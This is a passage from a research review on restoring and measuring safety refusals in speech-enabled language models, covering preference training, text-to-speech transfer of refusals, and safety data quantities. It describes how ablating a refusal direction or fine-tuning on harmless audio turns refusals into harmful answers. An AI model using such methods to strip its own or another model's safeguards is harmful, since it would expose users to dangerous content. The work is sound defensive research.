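All of this depends on the reversed pairs, in which the refusal is the rejected response. If the refusal is preferred in every pair, a model can fit the data by refusing everything. *Suan* (2026), which proposes a modified loss and tests it on eight text models, finds that standard direct preference methods often cause over-refusal and make models less useful.

### A falling loss with fewer refusals

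The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the refusal had a log-ratio of −5 and the harmful answer −15, the loss would again be 0.313, but the refusal would be 148 times less likely than before. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which could include other harmful replies.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the probability of the preferred answer during preference training. They trained OLMo-1B, a small text model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. They then tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe prompts, using pairs of answers sampled from the model itself, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

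Razin and colleagues traced the problem to pairs whose two answers look very similar inside the model. A model that already refuses most harmful prompts will produce many such pairs. At a refusal rate of 74.4%, two independent samples would both be refusals for at least 55% of prompts. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the collapse and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

This matters for restoring refusals because a speech model that needs repair may still refuse most of the time. Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse about 7% of harmful prompts spoken in a neutral voice. At that rate, sampling two answers to each recording would give one refusal and one non-refusal at most 13% of the time, or about 1,300 clearly contrasting pairs from 10,000 recordings. A developer can get more pairs by writing or inducing the missing answer.

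### Where the pairs come from

*Voxtral* (2025) describes how Mistral made preference pairs for its Voxtral speech models. The model generated two answers to a spoken conversation. Mistral then replaced the audio with a transcript and used a text reward model to score the answers for quality and pick the better one. Mistral used this method in online DPO, which keeps generating new pairs from the current model as it changes. Online DPO improved answers more than standard DPO did.

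A judge that reads a transcript can't take tone or background sound into account. For most harmful requests, the words are probably enough to judge the response. But if the sound of a boxing gym makes an alarming question innocent, as in *AOR-Bench*, the judge might prefer the refusal, and training would then reinforce the mistake.

If a model rarely refuses, sampling its answers won't supply the refusals that preference optimisation needs as preferred answers. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried two other sources for Bilibili's 1.9-billion-parameter chat model: a collection of human-written refusals, and refusals the model generated under a system prompt that made it refuse. The human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other things it had learned. The self-generated refusals taught it to refuse unsafe requests without these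 side effects, so Li and colleagues adopted them.

However, they give no refusal rates, their in-house benchmark has no safety category, and their model handles only text. Their finding is useful because they tried both methods, but it doesn't show how large the difference is or whether it would hold for speech.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. The human-written refusals used wording the model was unlikely to produce, so training had to change the model more to make them likely. Their published example suggests another reason. The human-written reply to a question about how to create a harmful computer virus consists of an apology, a statement that it cannot answer for now and an invitation to ask something else. Only the self-generated reply mentions computer viruses. The human-written reply would fit any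 prompt, so a model could learn to give it regardless of what the user asked. A human-written refusal that named the problem might do less damage, but Li and colleagues do not report testing one.

A speech developer could get self-generated refusals by playing the model each recording with a written instruction to refuse. The model may not follow the instruction, so it would be wise to check its answers. López-Ávila and colleagues used this method with written prompts, paired so that one was harmful and the other harmless. For the harmful prompts, they kept only verified refusals. They did not check the answers to the harmless prompts in an earlier version of their data, but in a later one they kept only verified non-refusals. They aimed to generate 40% clear cases, 40% borderline cases and 20% mixed cases. They used the answers for self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs,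 but a developer could make preference pairs from similar data by adding a rejected answer to each prompt.

### Preference training in recent speech models

Several developers already use preference optimisation on speech, mostly for purposes other than safety. Alibaba's *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* (2025) lists four aims for its DPO stage, none of which is safety: coping with real recordings, following spoken instructions, understanding audio and responding with empathy. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) describes a DPO stage that trains on speech and text together to improve answers and instruction following and to reduce hallucinations, and it doesn't list safety as an aim either.

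Preference optimisation is more complicated for models that answer aloud. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) applied DPO to every token, but the model's text and speech sometimes stopped matching. The paper suggests that DPO had damaged the model's ability to generate speech, and it removes the audio tokens from the loss. If a developer trained refusals this way, the preference signal would act only on the text tokens, and a spoken refusal would depend on the model's speech matching its text.

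Voxtral has had preference training on audio, yet Savoldi and colleagues found that it gave a fully harmful answer in roughly one case in four on RedVox. A model can therefore go through preference training and remain unsafe. This result is little evidence about DPO as a safety method, however, since Mistral describes using it to improve the quality of responses. A reward model that gives high scores to coherent, informative answers might even score a good answer to a harmful question above a refusal.

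The preference prompts in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open multimodal model, cover safety, code, mathematics and other topics. But they come from a collection made for the Olmo text models, so they are not evidence about spoken safety pairs. Microsoft had suitable material for spoken preference pairs when it trained Phi-4-Multimodal, because the text safety data it converted to speech included preference datasets. But Microsoft describes the speech stage as SFT, with one target answer for each recording. The Phi-4-Multimodal report mentions DPO only for an experimental reasoning version of the text model.

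Other developers use related methods. *MOSS-Audio Technical Report* (2026) describes a final phase of reinforcement learning to make the model more robust. In *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), the speech model answers recorded prompts and a text model supplies its own probabilities for each token of the answer. Training on these probabilities can also discourage unwanted answers. If the speech model started to comply with a harmful request that the text model would refuse, the text model would give that opening a low probability, and training would make the speech model less likely to produce it. The method's stated aims, though, are to transfer reasoning, instruction following and decisions about using tools.

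None of these reports seems to offer a measured effect of spoken safety pairs on refusals.

### DPO on transcription and spoken instructions

The best evidence that preference pairs can help with spoken input comes from speech recognition. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Oracle to Noisy Context*, trained a speech model to transcribe TED talks one utterance at a time. In the main version, the model also receives its own transcripts of the previous two utterances, so one mistake can lead to another. After SFT, they selected the training utterances on which the model's word error rate exceeded 20% and continued training on them in two ways: a second round of SFT on the correct transcripts, and DPO with the correct transcript as the preferred answer and the model's faulty one as the rejected answer.

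More SFT raised the word error rate on test talks from 5.47% to 6.10%, while DPO lowered it to 5.17%. On LibriSpeech, audiobook recordings that the model had not trained on, SFT raised the rate from 7.32% to 7.55% and DPO lowered it to 7.02%. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training settings and amounts of context, and DPO lowered the error rate on TED talks in nine of ten cases. Training on the model's own mistakes paired with the right answers seems to have helped more than further training on the right answers alone.

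However, the researchers had to reduce DPO's strength. They stored its changes in a separate low-rank adapter and ran the adapter at a quarter of its training strength. At five-eighths, the word error rate passed 50%. They appear to have chosen the strength using the same test results they report, although all three weaker settings they tried also beat the SFT model on TED talks. They describe no such adjustment for the second round of SFT, which may have put SFT at a disadvantage. Transcription is also an easier case for preference pairs than safety, because each recording has essentially one correct answer.

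*Enhancing Speech Large Language Models through Reinforced Behavior Alignment* (Liu and Liu, 2025) compares training methods on general spoken requests. Its DPO baseline trains on the best and worst answers to one request spoken in different voices. On Qwen2-Audio, DPO won 66.5% of comparisons on ordinary instructions, and SFT won 63.0%. On speech with fillers and false starts, DPO won 48.8% and SFT won 41.8%. These scores measure helpfulness, so a model could improve on them while refusing fewer harmful requests.

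### SFT alone against SFT plus DPO

There is very little direct evidence on spoken safety. The SEA experiments on Qwen2-Audio compared SFT and DPO as alternatives, but did not test DPO after SFT. DPO was no better than SFT at reducing harmful answers to fully spoken prompts.

A text experiment comes closer to the comparison missing from speech research. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language. They used SFT on 3,000 or 10,000 examples, then applied DPO to each resulting model. They tested all the models on 500 harmful prompts and 200 ordinary ones. The table gives percentages, and middling answers count as half in the helpfulness and fluency scores.

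| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Fluency of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100 | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 100 | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100 | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 100 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model how to refuse fluently and DPO taught it when to refuse. DPO cut over-refusal from 40.5% to 11.0%, but it also left the model scoring almost the same as before any training on every measure in the table, so it may have mostly undone the effects of SFT. The test also could not show a gain in safety, because even the untrained model was counted as refusing every harmful prompt, often because it failed to produce a coherent answer in Hausa.

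The 7,000 extra examples did not change over-refusal after DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that the extra pairs contained two safe answers of different quality, so they carried little information about the boundary between safe and unsafe.

For speech, the missing experiment would start from one SFT model that still answers some harmful spoken prompts and refuses some harmless ones. Researchers would leave one copy unchanged, give a second more SFT on the preferred responses, and train a third with DPO on the same recordings and preferred responses, plus the rejected responses. Without the second copy, they couldn't tell whether a gain from DPO came only from longer training. The recordings should include harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones, with answering preferred over refusing.

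The test would need new spoken prompts, both harmful and harmless, and a check that the model understood them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful answers from 6% to 3% at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 750 harmful prompts per model, or somewhat fewer if every model answers the same ones. *SpeechGuard* used 180 questions. The most informative result would be lower over-refusal at the same harmful-answer rate, since a developer who only wants fewer harmful answers can usually get them by adding more refusals to the SFT data.

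## Whether refusals carry over between text and speech

If refusals learned from written prompts also work on spoken ones, a developer can restore spoken refusals with text replay, without producing harmful audio. Otherwise, the model needs spoken safety data. Advocates of text replay expect a model to refuse the same request about equally often in text and speech, and expect training on written refusals to reduce harmful answers to speech nearly as much as training on spoken refusals would. Advocates of spoken data expect a gap that written examples can't fully close. The SEA results fell between these expectations, since training Qwen2-Audio on written examples helped with spoken prompts, but less than it helped with written ones.

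### The same requests in writing and in speech

Several groups have given models the same harmful prompts as text and as speech. They disagree about whether safety differs between the two, partly because they measure it differently. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* applies two measures to the same 520 prompts: the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase such as "I am sorry", and the share that GPT-4o judged to follow the request and give harmful information. The table shows both as percentages. The spoken prompts used a neutral synthetic voice.

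| Model | No refusal phrase: written | Spoken | Judged harmful: written | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.96 | 6.92 | 2.31 | 1.54 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.92 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.69 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 0.38 |
| SALMONN 7B | 19.81 | 82.69 | 23.65 | 34.23 |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.38 | 79.62 | 48.46 | 72.88 |
| Typhoon-audio | 56.35 | 84.23 | 45.19 | 64.04 |
| SpeechGPT | 8.85 | 34.62 | 19.04 | 17.50 |
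| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.15 | 5.19 | 1.15 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.88 | 3.65 | 2.12 | 1.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.92 | 8.46 | 1.35 | 3.08 |

Nine of the ten models did worse in speech when scored by refusal phrases, but only five did when a judge scored their answers for harm. Qwen2-Audio gave no refusal phrase for 5 written prompts and 36 spoken ones, yet the judge found 12 harmful answers to written prompts and 8 to spoken ones. Most of the spoken prompts it didn't refuse therefore got harmless answers, perhaps because the model misheard the question or replied vaguely. For the two SALMONN models and Typhoon-audio, the gap between text and speech is large on both measures.

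*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 246 harmful prompts. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 17.0% of the prompts when written and 21.5% when spoken, but the gap varied widely between models. LLaMA-Omni's rate rose from 9.6% for written prompts to 58.9% for spoken ones, while Qwen2-Audio's rose only from 6.9% to 7.3%. Two early models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, gave more harmful answers to written prompts, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the models' poor handling of audio.

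More recent models show almost no drop in refusals when plainly worded requests are spoken instead of written. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of speech models, seven of which also accept text. In English, the largest drop in refusal rate from text to clean speech was 0.9 percentage points, for Kimi-Audio (99.4% to 98.5%). Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in speech (92.1%) than in text (82.5%). In Chinese, the largest drop was 1.6 points. When the recordings had varied speakers and some background sound, Gemini 3 Flash's refusal rate in Chinese fell 4.4 points, from 89.1% in text to 84.7% in speech.

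These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the studies share almost no models. None of the eight models appears in the speaker-emotion tests, and only GPT-4o-Audio appears in *JALMBench*. Wang and colleagues also score differently, counting a safe redirection as a refusal, and they discarded any recording with a word error rate above 5%, so the models had far fewer chances to mishear. The choice of prompts can matter even more. *SARSteer* reports that Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 2.88% of spoken prompts from AdvBench and 51.60% of those from Figstep-audio, a much larger difference than most of the gaps between text and speech. Newer models may well be better at refusing harmful spoken requests, but nobody has run the old and new models on the same test.

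Gemini 3 Pro's protection of secrets such as card numbers and passwords carried over less well than its refusals of harmful requests. When asked in writing to repeat, format or save a secret, it disclosed the secret 23.9% of the time, compared with 77.7% in clean speech. Its speech components can't be the whole explanation, because it refused harmful requests slightly more often through those same components than in writing. Wang and colleagues' open models showed no such jump and mostly leaked a little less in speech.

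### Whether text and speech share a refusal direction

Similar refusal rates could come from one mechanism that serves both forms or from two that developers trained separately. Text replay has a much better chance if there is only one. Foo and Lee looked for it with 588 pairs of harmful and harmless spoken prompts. At each layer they took the average activation for the harmful prompts, $\mu_H$, and for the harmless ones, $\mu_B$, and computed a direction $r$ of length one. They then removed that direction from each activation $x$:

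$$r = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_B \rVert}, \qquad x_\perp = x - (x^\top r)\,r$$

Finally, they stretched $x_\perp$ back to the original length of $x$. For example, if $r$ is $(1, 0)$ and $x$ is $(3, 4)$, removing the component along $r$ leaves $(0, 4)$, and stretching gives $(0, 5)$. They tested four of the five models on kinds of harm they had not used to find the direction.

Removing the speech direction at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni sharply lowers the score for opening with a refusal. To compare speech with text, Foo and Lee found a second direction by giving the backbone the same prompts as text, without using the speech components. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech lowered the score 99% as much as removing the speech direction did. On written prompts, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The cosine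 similarity between the two directions was 0.76, an angle of about 40 degrees, whereas unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart.

In this model, text and speech seem to share most of what refusal depends on. This favors text replay, because training that strengthens written refusals would probably act on activations that spoken refusals also use. However, all the speech was synthesized word for word from the written prompts, so the model may have recovered a transcript and handled it as text. Foo and Lee partly addressed this with 47 reworded recordings, on which removing the direction still had 75% of its usual effect. The model's response to natural speech could also depend on cues such as hesitation or an angry tone.

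A lower score also doesn't always change the answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 49% for Voxtral, 24% for Audio Flamingo 3, 10% for Ultravox and none for DeSTA2.5-Audio. All five models depended more on directions in the backbone than on those tested where speech enters it. But Foo and Lee compared text and speech directions only in Qwen2.5-Omni, whose spoken refusals were intact. They dropped LLaMA-Omni before this analysis because it refused almost nothing. LLaMA-Omni had the large gap in *JALMBench*, so it would have been the most useful model for testing whether text and speech stop sharing a direction when spoken refusals fail.

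*SARSteer* reports less consistent results in other models. It built one steering vector from speech alone, by taking the average activation for harmful recordings that the model refused and subtracting the average for those it answered. Adding this vector was meant to increase refusals, but it raised the rate of harmful answers from 51.6% to 90.8% on Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 30.7% on Kimi-Audio. A vector derived from a written refusal lowered the rate on both models. The paper concludes that speech activations are unsuitable for steering and that refusal signals should come from text.

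That conclusion is too broad, because Foo and Lee's speech-derived direction worked as expected in Qwen2.5-Omni. Adding it to harmless prompts raised the refusal score by 7.24. The vector from refused and answered recordings may mostly have captured differences in topic, since a model tends to refuse some kinds of harm more than others. Even so, the success of the text-derived vector on Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio suggests that those models also use a refusal signal that text can reach. (*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that refusal directions from text transfer to images and video as well, though misalignment between the kinds of input leads to refusals of safe ones.)

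### Harmless fine-tuning in two forms

Roh and colleagues studied how fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, and directly compared text with speech in part of their experiment. They trained low-rank adapters on the backbones of Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, keeping the speech encoders frozen. Their main dataset, SD-QA, contains 6,083 spoken factual questions from speakers in 11 English accent regions.

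They suspected that harmless recordings would do more damage if they resembled harmful ones. To measure resemblance, they converted each recording to a vector and computed its distance from every harmful prompt:

$$d(b, h) = 1 - \frac{e_b \cdot e_h}{\lVert e_b\rVert\,\lVert e_h\rVert}$$

Here $e_b$ is the vector for a harmless recording and $e_h$ the vector for a harmful one. They ranked the harmless recordings by distance to the nearest harmful recording and trained on the closest 25%, 50% or 75%. They ranked them in four ways: by the meaning of the transcripts, by the sound of the voices, by a mixture of both, and with each model's own encoder. The selected questions seem harmless. For example, one of the closest in sound and content to a request for hacking instructions is about when the polio vaccine was developed.

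The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 520 spoken AdvBench prompts after training on random recordings and on those closest in meaning.

| Model | Before | Random: 25% | 50% | 75% | Closest: 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 5.38 | 2.88 | 32.69 | 87.12 | 27.50 | 16.92 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 13.85 | 18.27 | 24.62 | 20.19 | 14.23 | 32.12 |
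| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19 | 12.31 | 10.96 | 9.42 | 12.50 | 2.69 |

When a second test set, SafetyBench, is included, training on random harmless data raised the harmful-answer rate in 15 of 18 conditions. The highest rate, 87.12% for Kimi-Audio, is not typical. The same fine-tuned model rose only from 14.16% to 26.30% on SafetyBench, and for the other two models, the recordings closest in meaning were not consistently more damaging than random ones. Roh and colleagues conclude that the most damaging kind of resemblance depends on a model's encoder and projector. They identify a mixture of meaning and sound as the most damaging for Audio Flamingo 3, but that model's highest AdvBench rate came from ranking by meaning, and a random 75% of the data did about as much damage as the mixture. The results show that training on harmless speech can badly weaken refusals, but they are less convincing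 about which recordings do the most damage.

For the comparison with text, Roh and colleagues took the recordings closest in meaning and trained on their transcripts instead, with the same questions, adapter settings and number of steps. They left out Kimi-Audio because its public training recipe always requires audio, which would also rule out text replay for anyone who uses that recipe unchanged. On the closest 25%, the two remaining models reacted in opposite ways:

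| Model | Before | Trained on text | Trained on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 2.12 | 20.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 16.35 | 9.42 |

These are again percentages of harmful answers to spoken AdvBench prompts. Qwen2.5-Omni also did worse after text training in most of the other conditions. Text training changed how both models responded to speech, so the backbone can't keep text and speech fully separate. The Qwen2.5-Omni result fits Foo and Lee's shared direction. If training on harmless text can weaken that model's spoken refusals, training on written refusals can probably strengthen them.

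Roh and colleagues attribute the contrast to how speech enters each backbone. Audio Flamingo 3 has a two-layer projector that, in their account, compresses speech into a region far from the text on which the backbone learned to refuse. Audio training disturbs refusals in that region, while text training has little effect on them. Qwen2.5-Omni passes on its encoder's output with little change, so speech and text overlap and training on either affects both. If they are right, text replay should work better for Qwen2.5-Omni than for Audio Flamingo 3.

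The explanation is plausible, and the comparison is stronger because the two models share a backbone. But the models also differ in their earlier speech training, and Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni with a learning rate five times the other model's. A lower rate might have preserved its refusals during text training. The researchers also tested only spoken prompts, so their results can't show whether audio training weakened refusals of written prompts. Yang and colleagues did find this effect in Qwen2-Audio, whose harmful answers to written questions more than tripled after training on spoken questions with ordinary answers.

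The sound of the training data can matter even when the words stay the same. In Kimi-Audio's worst case, the harmful-answer rate was 87.12%. When Roh and colleagues repeated it with background noise mixed into the training recordings, the rate was 0.96% with café noise and 18.46% with traffic noise. They call this test exploratory, and it covers one model, but for Kimi-Audio at least, the text of the training data isn't enough to predict the effect of speech training.

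### Detecting harm without refusing

Roh and colleagues argue that their fine-tuned models still detected harm but had stopped refusing. They base this partly on their own refusal direction, which is the average activation for prompts the original model refused minus the average for those it answered. At layer 26 of Audio Flamingo 3, the average activation for harmful prompts fell from about 186 units along this direction to about 34 after audio training on the closest 25%, and to about 8 after audio training on the closest 75%. Text training on the closest 25% left it nearly unchanged. The speech encoder was frozen, so any information it extracted about a harmful request still reached the projector.

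This is good evidence that refusal weakened in Audio Flamingo 3, but weaker evidence that the ability to detect harmful requests survived. Fine-tuning left the encoder unchanged but altered the backbone, which might have lost that ability. Roh and colleagues did not test for this inside the fine-tuned models. Their direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is also shaky because the original model had answered only one of the 520 prompts, so one side of the comparison rested on a single prompt.

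A stronger argument comes from one of the two defences Roh and colleagues tested, a three-sentence system prompt that tells the model to refuse illegal, harmful or unethical requests. They tried it on badly damaged versions of all three models. On AdvBench, the rate of harmful answers fell from 65.58% to 0% for Kimi-Audio, from 24.42% to 0% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.09% to 0.58% for Qwen2.5-Omni. On SafetyBench, the rates fell to between 0.43% and 5.92%. To refuse only harmful requests, a model must still be able to recognise them. But Roh and colleagues don't report how many harmless requests the models refused with the prompt, and a model that refused everything would score just as well. A similar prompt in Feng and colleagues' tests made models refuse far more harmless requests.

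If the damaged models can still detect harmful requests, a small amount of safety data might be enough to restore refusals, because training would only have to link that detection to refusal again. This is an inference, since Roh and colleagues did not retrain any of the damaged models on written or spoken refusals.

Their other defence trains the model on the harmless recordings farthest from harmful prompts. It kept Audio Flamingo 3's AdvBench rate below its starting point in every condition. Ranking recordings by meaning worked for Kimi-Audio, but ranking them by sound was unreliable, and one set chosen that way raised the rate to 21.54%. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate rose in every condition, reaching 10.77% in one. Filtering the data takes little work, but it can't replace refusal training for a model like Qwen2.5-Omni.

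*VoxSafeBench* offers separate evidence that detecting harm and refusing are different abilities. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 98.0% of English spoken requests involving credentials as sensitive when asked, but disclosed the secret in 88.8% of them when asked to handle the requests. Kimi-Audio showed the opposite pattern with plainly harmful English speech, refusing 98.5% of requests but classifying only 58.5% as unsafe when asked. Developers therefore have to test refusals directly to know whether a model has kept them.

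### The encoder, the projector and a deciding experiment

Peng and colleagues suggest that whether written safety training carries over to speech depends on how a model encodes speech. GLM-4-Voice turns speech into discrete tokens and processes them alongside text tokens. It gave harmful answers at nearly equal rates, 18.7% for written prompts and 19.5% for spoken ones. (Another table in the paper gives 26.4% for the same spoken prompts.) LLaMA-Omni uses continuous vectors, and in a plot of its last-layer activations, harmless and harmful speech formed a single cluster while written prompts stayed apart. But Qwen2-Audio also uses continuous vectors and had hardly any gap between written and spoken prompts, so discrete tokens may help but are evidently not necessary.

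According to Foo and Lee, DeSTA2.5-Audio has a frozen backbone that receives a transcript along with the speech vectors. In the speaker-emotion tests, the judge found that the model gave fewer harmful answers to spoken prompts than to written ones. A model that reads a transcript can directly use the refusals it learned from text, which makes it a favourable case for text-only safety training.

The encoder and projector therefore matter a good deal, as does the training that connects them to the backbone, but existing comparisons vary the components and the training at once. Text replay looks most promising for models like Qwen2.5-Omni, in which the spoken and written forms overlap. It looks least promising for models like LLaMA-Omni, though this is a guess because nobody has tried to repair LLaMA-Omni with written refusals.

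An experiment with equal amounts of written and spoken safety data could settle whether refusals carry over between text and speech. Researchers would train copies of one speech model on the same harmless spoken instructions. One copy would get no safety data, another would get written harmful prompts with refusals, and a third would get the same prompts voiced by TTS with the same refusals. A fourth could get half of each set. Researchers would then test every copy on new harmful and harmless prompts, both written and spoken. Peri and colleagues came close to this design in *SpeechGuard*, but they tested each model only in the form it was trained on.

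If $h_0$ is the harmful-answer rate on spoken prompts without safety data, $h_t$ the rate after written refusals and $h_s$ the rate after spoken ones, then the share of the benefit that carries over from text is

$$\tau = \frac{h_0 - h_t}{h_0 - h_s}$$

Suppose the three rates are 40%, 12% and 5%. Then $\tau$ is 28/35, or 0.8, and the developer has to decide whether the remaining seven points are worth the cost of making audio. The SEA results for Qwen2-Audio, which used artificial vectors in place of speech, suggest that $\tau$ would be roughly 0.53 for SFT and 0.92 for DPO. Real recordings might have done better or worse than the vectors.

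The experiment should include at least one model with a large gap between text and speech and one with almost none. Better still, researchers could attach two different projectors to the same encoder and backbone and give both versions the same speech training, so that any difference in $\tau$ would come from the projector. If $\tau$ turned out to be high wherever the original gap was small, a developer could test a model on a few hundred harmful prompts as both text and speech and use the measured gap to choose between text replay and spoken data.

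## How much safety data is needed

A speech model trained on too few spoken refusals may keep answering harmful requests, while one trained on too many may start refusing harmless ones. Most of the evidence on the right amount comes from text models, since no published speech experiment seems to have varied the number of harmful training prompts while keeping the model the same.

### A few hundred examples

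An early text experiment suggested that a few hundred examples are enough. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to turn 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers into instructions, and to write safe responses, mostly refusals. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mix. The experiment instilled refusals rather than restoring them, since LLaMA trained on ordinary instructions alone gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand.

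Bianchi and colleagues found that harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples (2.4% to 4.8% of the mix) lowered it substantially and barely changed scores on standard tests of general ability. With 2,000 examples (9.1% of the mix), the most they tried, LLaMA 7B was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts like "Where can I shoot a photo?"

The over-refusal finding applies to safety data that has refusals but no harmless prompts resembling the harmful ones. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) points out that the safety data used lacked such prompts, and Bianchi and colleagues also suspect that this contributed to the problem. A set of the same size that included them might have given a quite different result.

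The form of the prompts also mattered. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on the original questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained on instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house." Adding more examples in one form may therefore be a poor substitute for including some in another form.

Two hundred refusal examples can be enough for plainly worded harmful requests. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 pretrained-only text models on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Four of the models, with 9 to 70 billion parameters, then complied with at most 7% of the prompts in two harmful test sets. But one model, Llama-2-70B, answered only 64% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. When its training data included an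 explanation written by GPT-4 before each refusal, it answered 96% of them and still complied with no more than 1% of harmful prompts.

The number of safety examples was the same in both cases, so over-refusal depends heavily on how the answers are written. *Refuse without Refusal* supports this with safety sets of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples. At every size, models trained on answers that gave only reasons refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on answers that included a refusal statement.

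### Smaller gains and higher costs

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested much larger amounts of safety data in *Equilibrate RLHF*, using two text models that already followed instructions. They trained the models with DPO on about 260,000 general examples mixed with 20,000 or 60,000 safety examples. They also tested 14,000 safety examples, chosen by type of harm, with a modified form of DPO. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to 10,000 difficult prompts from a search app and the average score on 12 tests of general ability.

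| Safety training | Llama-3-8B: safe | General ability | Qwen2-7B: safe | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 67.3 | 54.5 | 79.5 |
| 20,000 examples | 70.9 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 79.3 |
| 60,000 examples | 77.6 | 59.8 | 76.6 | 71.0 |
| 14,000 chosen examples, modified DPO | 90.2 | 67.9 | 90.8 | 80.4 |

The first 20,000 examples raised Llama's safety score by 17.1 points without lowering its general ability. The next 40,000 added 6.6 points but lowered general ability by 7.5 points. The smaller set did best on these prompts, but the experiment changed the training method along with the data, so the result can't be attributed to the choice of examples alone.

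Tan and colleagues also found that different kinds of safety data run out of value at different points. Examples of harmful intent, such as insults and attempts to manipulate, added little after about 3,000. Examples involving harmful facts kept helping for much longer, which the researchers attribute to gaps in the model's knowledge. A model needs to know that acetomorphine is heroin, for instance, to treat it differently from acetaminophen, a common painkiller. (A speech model also has to hear the difference.)

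The share of refusals in the mix affects over-refusal more directly. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) varied this share for several text models that already refused most harmful prompts, so the experiment is closer to restoring refusals than to teaching them from scratch. The table gives refusal rates in per cent for one of these models, ALLaM.

| Refusals in the training mix | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
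|---|---|---|
| No further training | 86.2 | 19.4 |
| 5% | 92.3 | 16.5 |
| 20% | 94.7 | 25.8 |
| 25% | 94.4 | 27.7 |
| 30% | 94.7 | 28.1 |

Raising the share of safety data from 5% to 30% increased refusals of harmful prompts by 2.4 points and refusals of harmless ones by 11.6. Some of that difference may come from the order of the data, because the 5% mix put the harmless examples first and the other mixes were shuffled. Still, for a model that starts out this safe, the small gain doesn't seem worth the extra refusals of harmless prompts.

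*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports the same pattern of shrinking safety gains and rising over-refusal, and recommends smaller, carefully selected samples. More safety data can also make a model less safe. In *DataRx* (2026), a small number of examples from the Aegis collection greatly reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning on school mathematics, but larger shares sometimes increased them again. The paper suggests that the model overfitted because the examples covered too few kinds of risk.

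A developer can also lower the share of refusals in the training mix by adding general data. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, trained a small Portuguese text model on a fixed set of 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers while varying the amount of general data. As general data rose from 10% to 50% of the mix, over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9%. The model refused all 16 harmful test prompts with up to 30% general data, and 14 or 15 of them with more.

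Over-refusal rose again to 11.8% at 60%, but the test had only 34 harmless prompts, so the rise was from two refusals to four. The large fall is more convincing. It also matches an earlier mistake by the same researchers, whose model refused half of the harmless prompts after they expanded their refusals to 1,539 but left the general data at 200 examples.

### 6,600 harmful recordings beside 160,000 harmless ones

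In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed figures for speech. They built two speech models, with FLAN-T5 backbones of 800 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained both models first to transcribe 960 hours of audiobooks, then to answer spoken questions using 160,000 examples. These examples last 150 hours, the same as the training set in *SpeechGuard*.

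For safety training, the researchers collected harmful prompts and safe answers from four text sources and voiced the prompts with two TTS systems. This produced 6,600 recordings lasting 4 hours in total. Next to the 160,000 other examples, they make up

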